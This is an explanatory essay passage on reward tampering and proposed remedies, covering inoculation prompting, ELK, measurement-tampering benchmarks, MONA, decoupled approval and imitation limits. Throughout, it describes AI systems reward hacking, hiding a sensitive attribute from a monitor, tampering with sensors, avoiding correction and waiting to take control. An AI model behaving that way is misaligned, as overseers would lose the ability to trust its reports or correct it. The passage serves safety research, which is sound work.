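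Anthropic then gave these models ordinary safety training, based on human judgements of chat-like conversations. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled chats. On tasks where the model acted more independently, such as using software tools, up to 70 per cent of the original effect remained in some tests.

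The models may have learned to behave well only in the kind of situation the safety training covered, rather than to hide anything. Either way, the developers can infer little about behaviour in one setting from a clean result in another.

Changing the instructions during training worked better. MacDiarmid and colleagues told the models that reward hacking was acceptable in those tasks, and removed this instruction afterwards. This method, called inoculation prompting, reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent. They think that models learned from earlier training text to associate cheating with being a bad AI in general, and that a model with permission can cheat without that association. Anthropic has started using the method to train Claude.

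Like gradient routing, inoculation prompting aims to limit what the model learns from cheating about how to behave elsewhere, rather than to punish the cheating. But if a robot has learned that covering the lens is fine with permission, it may still look for permission, or see it where nobody gave any.

Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this worry. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, under an instruction to adopt unexpected characters in role play. When tested without the instruction, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler, whereas models trained without it did so 31 per cent of the time. When tested with the instruction, the models trained with it called themselves Hitler nearly every time. Some also did so after instructions with the opposite meaning.

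Researchers also tested safety training on models that had learned to write insecure code. After training on 10,000 examples of good conversation, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The rate was about ten times higher when the prompt resembled the coding task, but that was only 0.41 per cent. Safety training removed most of the problem in this case, but what remained was easy to miss because ordinary questions rarely revealed it.

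These experiments trained models on a small scale with fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning. Two further tests suggest that this difference matters. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers, the original instruction brought out misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when it was trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, so inoculation may well be more reliable for them than these experiments suggest.

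### Testing for an agent that waits

None of these experiments tests whether a model has learned to wait until an attempt is likely to succeed. The models could cheat repeatedly at little risk, and nothing they did could have put them beyond their developers' control. An agent waiting for a better chance might have looked honest throughout.

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra considers a developer that trains one powerful network with human feedback on many tasks. In the essay's *Appendices* on the blog Cold Takes, she writes that she expects this approach to lead to an AI takeover eventually, even if developers test for unintended behaviour and change the training to remove it. The experiments show only that removing visible unintended behaviour sometimes leaves the rest in place.

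A direct test would give the system what looks like a real and safe opportunity to take control. If the system takes it, developers will be tempted to penalise it and run the test again. But the penalty then becomes a training example, and the system may learn to recognise tests rather than to stop seeking control. For a similar reason, Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping some monitoring out of training, so that developers can check whether a model has adapted to the monitors it trained against.

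A system that passes a test by not taking control may still have doubted that the opportunity was real. Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she didn't yet know which tests or arguments would convince her that a model had "a sufficiently deeply rooted motivation to not try to escape human control".

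## Can an agent be made to value the world instead of its observations?

Designers wouldn't need to punish a robot for covering its lens if the robot placed no value on a false picture. Hibbard tried to define such an agent in 2012, in reply to Ring and Orseau's delusion box. Under his "model-based utility function", the agent infers a model of the world from all its past actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of the world in that model. The agents that used the delusion box scored their observations directly.

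### Dogs in the kitchen

Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. His dogs are out of sight as he writes, but he is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he can't hear them he believes they are resting. He cares whether they are happy, and judges that they are by using a mental model he built from earlier observations. When he watches a film on television, his observations are false, but he knows the film is make-believe, so it doesn't change his beliefs about the real world.

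In the formal version, $h$ is the history of the agent's actions and observations, $q$ is the model it has learned, and $z$ is one possible history of the model's hidden states. The utility is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

The agent works out how probable each hidden history is, scores each one, and takes the weighted average.

A cleaning robot that values a clean floor gains nothing by hanging a white cloth over its camera lens. Suppose a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty floor 0, and the robot thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the floor is clean. With the cloth in place, the picture shows no dirt, but it would look the same whether or not the floor was clean, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 20 per cent and the expected utility at 0.2. If vacuuming would raise the probability to 95 per cent, the robot does better to vacuum.

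Covering the lens can also deprive the agent of information it needs. In one of Hibbard's two worked examples, a hidden bit takes a random value at every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent guesses the bit's next value and scores 1 when it is right. If it watches the bit, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to overwrite them.

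The agent can discover the hidden bit by experimenting. It overwrites its observation for a step or two, stops, and finds that the old value has returned, so something other than the observation must have stored that value. This resembles Cohen's test with the sheet of paper, but the utility function of Hibbard's agent already refers to the hidden bit, so the agent isn't trying to find out what to maximise.

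Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates this by examples and doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents. The examples are also easier than the robot's task, because the agent only has to guess a hidden variable and can't change it. If the world is fully predictable and the agent has learned how it works, further observations are worth nothing to it, so it would have no reason to keep the lens clear, though it would also gain nothing from a false picture.

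### What the designers have to supply

Designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't name a variable in that model. Hibbard proposes that they write a specification, which the agent later matches to something in the model. For example, the utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designers could describe Smith by his name, address and photographs, and the agent would have to find him in its model and then find the part that represents his health. Until its model is good enough, a temporary utility function rewards the agent for learning.

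If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. Hibbard assumes a matching algorithm exists but doesn't describe one. He expects the approach to work in the physical world, where designers know a lot about what the agent will find, but not in arbitrary environments.

In his 2013 note, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but says that agents with inaccurate models would have simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But even with an accurate model, the agent's goal specification may match the wrong thing. An accurate model of the house includes both the floor and the camera's picture of the floor, and a specification made of photographs of clean floors might match either.

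### Reading incentives off a diagram

Hibbard had to analyse each of his examples separately. Everitt and colleagues (2021) use a more general tool, the causal influence diagram, which shows what an agent could have a reason to influence. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows information the agent has when it decides.

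An agent has an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. On the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the event, to a reward. If no such path passes through tampering, the agent has no motive to tamper, but the presence of a path doesn't prove that it has one, because an arrow shows only a possible effect.

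The world of rocks and diamonds described earlier has a path that the designers want and one they don't:

$$A_1\to S_2\to R_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2.$$

On the left, the agent's action $A_1$ pushes a diamond into the goal area, which changes the state $S_2$ and so the reward $R_2$. On the right, the agent steps on a tile that changes the settings $\Theta_2$ of the reward function, so the same objects earn more reward. The designers need to remove the right-hand path and keep the left-hand one.

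If an object affects the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that object is to make it more informative. For example, if a camera's picture affects a robot's reward only by guiding what the robot does next, the robot has a reason to wipe the lens but none to cover it.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

One way to remove the right-hand path is to have the agent judge every possible future by the reward function it has now. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for agents that could rewrite all of their own code. A standard agent at step $k$ maximises the sum on the left, and an agent of Schmidhuber's kind maximises the sum on the right:

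$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. The settings $\Theta_k$ are already in place when the agent acts, so its action can't change them. Suppose the robot considers rewriting its program so that every picture earns 1. It scores that future with its current program, which still counts dirty pixels, so it sees no benefit in the rewrite.

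Everitt and colleagues call this "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. They show that its effect depends on whether the agent anticipates that a changed reward function would change its later actions. If it does, it has a reason to prevent the change. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, where the initial settings wrongly reward rocks, this agent collects rocks and avoids both the tiles and the user who would correct it. It no longer tampers to get a higher score, but the user can't correct it.

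The other kind of agent plans as if its current reward function would guide all its future actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But it may act inconsistently, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA, a similar algorithm, may anticipate them.

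Both versions require the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions, and to score states of the world rather than its own settings. The version that anticipates changes also requires the function to carry no information about how the world works. These conditions can fail in practice. For instance, if people or other machines can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

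### Agents that plan for correction

An agent that ignores future corrections can't prepare for them. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider agents that try to learn the intended reward function but can't choose what they will learn.

In one design, the agent treats everything the user says or does as evidence about the intended reward function. The designers must specify how the user's behaviour relates to that function, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn the relationship from data. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

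Another design avoids this problem by having the agent maximise the reward function the user would have installed if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent gains nothing by misleading the real user, because its actual behaviour does not change what the user would have installed under that policy.

| Agent | Best behaviour in the rocks-and-diamonds world |
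|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Changes the settings and collects both rocks and diamonds |
| Uses today's function and anticipates changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses today's function and ignores changes | Accepts correction and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's corrections as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
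| Predicts the correction it would have received under a harmless policy | Collects diamonds |

Both learning agents may still have an incentive to seek more information about the intended function. This is usually desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might interrogate the user by force.

### Fake diamonds on the lens

These remedies protect the reward function but not its inputs. If a robot judges every future by its current reward function, and that function scores camera images, the robot still gains by covering the lens.

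Everitt and colleagues show this with another version of their grid. The agent sees only four squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view each time the agent steps on it. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. On the diagram, the path from action to reward now passes through the relationship between the world and the observation.

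The agent in this example shares its view with the reward function, so tampering also makes it harder for the agent to see, which gives it some reason to keep the view clear. If designers gave the reward function a separate camera, perhaps to make it more secure, the incentive to tamper would be stronger, because the agent could cover that camera and still see.

In principle, a reward function that reads the agent's entire history could solve the problem by giving reward only if the agent had taken exactly the right actions. In the diamond world, these are one step up, then steps to the right, then stopping. Everitt and colleagues accept that this is hardly practical, because designers who knew the right actions could usually program them directly.

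Their more useful remedy adapts Hibbard's idea. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input, so observations affect reward only by informing those beliefs. The agent must also plan as if it would keep its current model, for the same reason that it must ignore changes to its reward function. Otherwise it may resist improvements to the model.

The remedy works only if the reward function can interpret the robot's beliefs correctly. Suppose its model stores a 90 per cent chance of a clean floor as the pair (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old order would then reward the robot for believing the floor is dirty.

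The agent's beliefs must also include the facts its goal depends on. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to represent the real diamonds only if they might affect what the agent sees later. In the diamond world they do, because the agent can clear the fake pictures from its view. But if a robot permanently glued the cloth to its lens, the floor would never again affect the picture, and training on later pictures would not encourage the model to keep track of it.

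Everitt and colleagues claim that designers can combine these principles so that, under reasonable assumptions, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward. They don't claim to have built such an agent, and describe practical algorithms and experiments as the next step. They also leave open how to choose a good reward function, and they don't cover the possibility, central to Turner's argument, that a trained network acquires aims different from the objective its designers gave it.

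### Does the remedy need a perfect model?

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen objects that judging futures by the current reward function doesn't solve the main problem, because the agent would still want whatever observations that function scores most highly. It might create other agents to gain power and supply those observations. Everitt and colleagues agree that this remedy doesn't prevent input tampering, so they offer a separate one. But Cohen calls that one unworkable in general, because he thinks it requires designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

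This seems too strong. Hibbard's agent learns its model, and Everitt and colleagues allow for a model that changes with further training. But their remedy does require someone to identify which part of the model represents the floor. Designers who wrote the model themselves would know this, but with a learned model they have to find out. If they do so by giving examples of clean and dirty floors, the examples may fit the camera's picture of the floor as well as they fit the floor itself. Cohen's argument about the box and the camera then applies to the search for the right variable.

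Cohen also calls tampering with the reward function a "phantom" problem for agents that plan with a model. If designers give such an agent its reward function, it need not model the function as a physical object, so it never considers changing the function. This design resembles the agent that uses its current reward function and ignores changes to it, so the two sides disagree more about how much the design achieves than about the design itself.

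### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of finding the right facts inside a learned model. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. A model takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out actions whose predicted videos they would approve of.

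An AI guarding a diamond could protect it, or could let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway. People who see only the video can't tell the difference. Extra cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways to fool them.

The prediction model should contain the missing information, because it could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show unless its calculations reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a "reporter", a second output that uses the same internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If the reporter were honest, people could reject any plan that only looked good on camera.

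The designers can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer, for example when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" converts the model's description of the world into human terms. For example, if the model records what is at every point in space, the translator would look up where the diamond is and answer "in the thief's bag". A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

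| What will happen | What the video will show | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

Training includes no cases like the bottom row, because people can't label them correctly. If the labels contain human mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. The direct translator corresponds to Cohen's distal model, and the human simulator corresponds to a proximal one. But designers can examine the model's internal calculations as well as its answers, which Cohen's agent cannot do.

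Christiano and colleagues test each proposal by looking for any plausible case in which it would fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example. One proposal, based on the table, is to favour reporters whose answers vary more, since the simulator answers "yes" in both rows. But a dishonest reporter could use the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fitted the video, so its answers would vary without being true.

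In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards a solution or clearly understand why the problem was hard.

### Looking for the normal reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a later approach that doesn't require the reporter to answer questions. Researchers would start with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is there, and find an explanation of how the model comes to predict a diamond in those cases. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, they would check whether the same explanation applies.

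The normal explanation might be that light reaches the camera from an arrangement of atoms that stays in place. If a thief tampers with the camera, the light no longer comes from those atoms. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check, because the original arrangement didn't stay in place during the swap. The researchers don't have to define a diamond or foresee how someone might steal it.

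The centre didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, a widely used family of methods can identify which features are active in a network but not which mechanisms are active. Detecting an unusual mechanism requires a way to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins.

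### Tests on tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a practical test. It uses short generated Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that contains a diamond. Three measurements report the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the list's printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, all three measurements are positive even though the robber has removed the diamond, because a hard rock remains and the protector has altered the code that reports the shine and the description.

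The researchers split their examples into a trusted set without tampering and an untrusted set with some. They trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to tell real successes from fake ones without correct labels for the untrusted set. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen real success ranks above a fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

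One of their techniques uses failed tampering. Fooling all three sensors usually takes several separate steps, and sometimes only one or two succeed. The measurements then disagree, which shows that something like tampering occurred even though nobody has labelled the example. The researchers trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise these cases, hoping it would also recognise tampering that fooled every sensor.

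| Data | Measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs about a diamond | Shine, hardness and printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI that must make a profit | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The classifier trained on disagreements did best, but was far from perfect |
| Instructions for editing a text | Whether the edited text has three properties | The same classifier beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
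| Programs that may contain errors | Whether test cases pass | The new techniques did worse than the simple baselines |

The upper bound in each case is the performance of a classifier trained with the correct labels. Roger and colleagues say in their main text that no technique came close to it in the diamond results, but their summary table lists four that did. The poor result on faulty programs is less surprising, because the models could barely predict which tests would pass.

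These results are a modest success at best. The researchers themselves wrote the tampering into the data, and their models had at most 7 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained no strong traces of failed tampering. A capable agent might leave none either if it waited until it could fool every sensor at once, and the classifier would then have no disagreements between sensors to learn from.

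More recent work has tested anomaly detection on other kinds of unusual behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors on models trained to answer wrongly in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. The researchers think such methods may already be useful in low-stakes settings, but not yet in high-stakes ones.

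*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports much better results on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. Its method checks how far trusted examples can account for the model's behaviour on a new input. In language models it scored at least 0.98 on the same scale for every type of backdoor tested. It also worked when attackers had disguised the model's internal activity to defeat other detectors.

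The Alignment Research Center had recommended backdoors as a clean test case because the normal behaviour and the triggered behaviour come from clearly different mechanisms. It also warned that backdoors are much more artificial than the difference between a real diamond and a tampered camera. A robot may use the same planning ability to cover its lens as it does to clean the floor. The 2026 paper offers only preliminary evidence on anomalies other than backdoors.

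## Can limits on planning or feedback remove the motive?

If designers can't find the part of a robot's learned model that represents the floor, they could still let the robot pursue reward but make taking control of its sensors a poor way to get it. They could limit how far ahead it plans, change which actions its feedback applies to, keep its behaviour close to what a trusted person would do, or shut it in a room until it has received all its rewards.

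### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Suppose the only cloth is thirty steps away. A robot that counts only its next reward has no reason to fetch the cloth, since the first step towards it earns nothing. But it has no reason to fetch the vacuum cleaner either. *MONA*, by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adds a reward for foresight. At each step an overseer judges how useful the robot's action looks for the future, and training favours the action with the highest

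$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The owner approves of walking to the vacuum cleaner and sees no point in walking to the linen cupboard.

The method targets reward hacks that need at least two steps, and it works even if the overseer wouldn't recognise the hack. On a causal influence diagram, no path leads from the robot's current action to a later reward it is trying to maximise. The robot could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, or by covering the lens if it already had the cloth in its gripper.

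Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In two of them, both methods trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on two-step tasks with the same reward function. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. A judge scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and bad programs that passed them. The MONA model earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

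In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances as worrying. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality. The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid it, so the penalty can't have taught it to do so.

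The third setting was a grid where the agent gets 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with a box can score twice, and the second reward offsets the penalty for up to a hundred extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the short-sighted one didn't. Using the original project's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of episodes after ordinary training and in none after MONA. This confirms the published figures but isn't a fresh replication.

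The drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. *MONA* gives the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players before it turned out to be brilliant. The agent can still do better than a person it learns from. Suppose approval measures how well an expert would do if they took over after each action. The trained agent then does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks either the expert's action or one that would lead to at least as much reward.

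But good approval is hard to supply. The grid experiment computed it from a policy that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced this with approval from trained classifiers, and the best run had no reward hacking but did the intended task in only 11.9 per cent of episodes, compared with 99.9 per cent with the original approval. The agent trained for about 1,500 steps instead of roughly a million, so it may just have learned very little. An agent that can hardly do anything won't block cameras either, so the absence of hacking isn't much evidence of safety.

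Overseers will be tempted to base approval on results, but doing so brings the problem back. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the overseer's approval of the rewritten application depended on how well that copy did. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a step looks good in advance, never on its results.

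Another objection is that training a network on one step at a time doesn't stop it from having long-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and claim only that their method removes the incentive that reward provides. The method also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, so designers have to make each step too small to do serious harm, which may be difficult for a very capable system.

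In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, partly because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face eighteen months later did not cause a catastrophe, but they worked on their scorer for days before OpenAI shut them down, so the case for waiting to use MONA looks weaker now.

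### Approval for a different action

A short-sighted robot with the cloth in its gripper still has a reason to cover the lens, because covering it improves the feedback on that very action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method that breaks the link between taking an action and receiving feedback on it. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor for feedback on the other, called the query. Training then changes only the probability of the query.

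Suppose the robot is equally likely to vacuum or cover the lens. The owner gives feedback of 1 for vacuuming and 0 for covering the lens, but covering the lens adds 10 to the feedback the robot receives at that step.

| What the feedback is about | Average feedback for vacuuming | Average feedback for covering the lens |
|---|---|---|
| The action the robot takes | 1 | 10 |
| An independently drawn query | 6 | 5 |

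In the second row, the robot covers the lens half the time, whichever action it asks about, so both queries gain 5 on average and vacuuming stays ahead by 1. A single coincidence can still reinforce covering the lens, but it is just as likely to reinforce vacuuming.

The general proof takes one line. If $k$ is the query, $\delta(s,k)$ the honest approval and $c$ the amount that tampering adds, the average update is

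$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k)+c)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]=\mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)]+\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)].$$

The last term is 0 because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so the changes to them cancel. The split into two terms is possible only because the query doesn't affect $c$.

Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores the feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

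| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on approval of a separate query | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
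| Reward that the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Short-sighted approval produced most of the improvement, even without separating the query from the action. Agents trained this way didn't seek out the blocks, but they threw a block if they came across one on the way to the apples. Separating the query from the action mostly stopped this. With policy gradients, the remaining tampering rate of 6 per cent matches that of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, so the remaining tampering may largely be accidental.

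The results are averages over only two training runs per method, and the approval came from a network trained with secure rewards. A human supervisor would find giving approval harder, because judging an action the agent doesn't take means imagining its consequences.

The proof fails if tampering can favour particular queries. For example, a robot might rewrite the owner's rating form so that "cover the lens" always gets top marks. Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and admit that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method might still work if the agent rarely takes such actions, and my own calculation supports this. If the robot covers the lens with probability $p$, and doing so adds 10 only to feedback about covering the lens, that query averages $10p$ while vacuuming gets 1. Training then favours covering the lens only once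 $p$ exceeds 10 per cent, whereas with ordinary approval it would do so from the start.

These experiments are six years old and did not involve language models. The closest later test is the loan task with the frozen copy, which *MONA* describes as conceptually related. That task also separated the trained model from the actions that determined its approval, but the model could still influence the frozen copy through what it wrote.

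### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the agent's long horizon and change how it handles doubt. Their agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a set share $\beta$ of its belief. It then chooses the policy $\pi$ whose worst result among those models is best:

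$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of models it has kept, and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of the policy if model $\nu$ is true.

Suppose cleaning earns 0.6 a step on both the distal and the proximal model, while covering the lens earns 1 on the proximal model and 0 on the distal one. An ordinary maximiser covers the lens once it assigns the proximal model a probability above 60 per cent. With $\beta$ at 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps cleaning as long as the distal model has a probability of at least 5 per cent. It also won't hold up a sheet of paper to test which model is right if doing so would reduce its reward at all on the distal model. It therefore violates Cohen's assumption that an advanced agent acts on the value of information.

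A curtain might still blow across the lens and refute the distal model. But the agent can also consider a model in which rewards continue as usual until the robot itself covers the lens, then stay at 0 forever. If the robot has never covered the lens, nothing in the agent's experience contradicts this second model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it and leaves the lens alone. Cohen and Hutter prove that designers can choose $\beta$ so that the agent never causes an event that hasn't happened before, with a probability as close to 1 as they like. The designers don't have to list the dangerous events, but they do have to limit the complexity of the events the guarantee covers.

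The same caution would stop the robot from trying a new and better mop. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, who chooses the action whenever the agent thinks the mentor might do much better. The mentor can safely introduce new things. Over time, the agent performs at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

Too much pessimism could leave the agent asking its mentor about everything. Cohen and Hutter cite earlier experiments by another researcher in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their guarantee that requests for help eventually die away solves this problem in theory, but it doesn't indicate how long a real mentor would have to wait.

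Nobody can run this agent, because its calculations are intractable, but researchers have applied a much simpler form of pessimism to language models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies it to systems that generate several answers and pick the one a reward model scores highest. The method lowers the scores of unusual answers, because the reward model is more likely to be wrong about them. The researchers tested it on mathematics and general reasoning questions, where the danger is a mistaken score rather than a model seizing its own reward channel.

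### Copying a trusted person

An agent that only imitates a person has no reward to protect. If the person would never cover the lens, a perfect copy wouldn't either. The main drawback is that the copy can't do better than the person.

An imperfect copy might still make a mistake that leads to situations the person would never have been in. Cohen and Hutter (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the person is to take each action, and uses the leftover probability to ask the person. Suppose one plausible model of the owner assigns probability 0.9 to vacuuming and 0 to covering the lens, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.3. An imitator that takes the lower figure for each action would vacuum with probability 0.6, never cover the lens, and ask her the remaining 40 per cent of the time. Cohen and Hutter prove that if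 an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge, its probability stays bounded with the imitator in charge, and that the questions quickly become rarer.

Developers of chatbots want more than imitation, so they start from a model that predicts human text and train it with reward, while penalising it for moving too far from the original. Cundy and Gleave's lie-detector experiments used a penalty like this. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, it is

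$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is now the trained policy and $\beta$ the original, called the base policy.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting divergence from the base policy isn't enough to restrain an advanced agent if the base policy is a careful imitation of a person. Such a policy is uncertain what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it must give some probability to actions she would never take. If it gives covering the lens a probability of one in a million, an agent that is certain to cover the lens at that moment adds about 20 bits of divergence. Always taking an action that the base policy takes half the time adds 1 bit per step, so one takeover adds about as much divergence as twenty steps of ordinary improvement.

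Keeping control doesn't have to take many more bits either. For every program that imitates the owner, there is a slightly longer one that imitates her until some new event, such as the first snowfall, and maximises reward from then on. Both fit the data equally well until it snows. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, it has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. An agent can therefore start maximising reward when it snows and use only about $\Delta$ bits over its whole remaining life. The pessimistic agent stays cautious because it gives weight to models in which everything changes after a new event. Here, giving weight to similar models of the owner lets the agent switch to maximising reward.

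More data helps little, because new events that are simple to describe keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also trained a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with reward and a KL penalty. The trained agent exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

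To fix this, they suggest using the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. It assigns zero probability to an action until it is confident that the person might take it, so until then optimising for reward can't make the action more likely. In theory this avoids the problem, but that imitator is also intractable, so they couldn't test it.

### Settling for a good plan

A quantiliser is an agent that limits how hard it searches for reward. It starts from a trusted distribution over plans, such as the plans people would make, ranks the plans by expected reward, and picks at random from the best fraction $f$. The idea came from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announces it.

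That best fraction has a total probability of $f$ in the trusted distribution, so the agent divides each plan's probability by $f$ to make the total 1. No plan becomes more than $1/f$ times as likely as before. If the trusted distribution tampers with probability $e$, the quantiliser does so with probability at most $e/f$. With $e=0.000001$ and $f=0.01$, that is

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.01}=0.0001,$$

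or one in ten thousand.

| Fraction $f$ | Highest chance of tampering when $e=0.000001$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1 |

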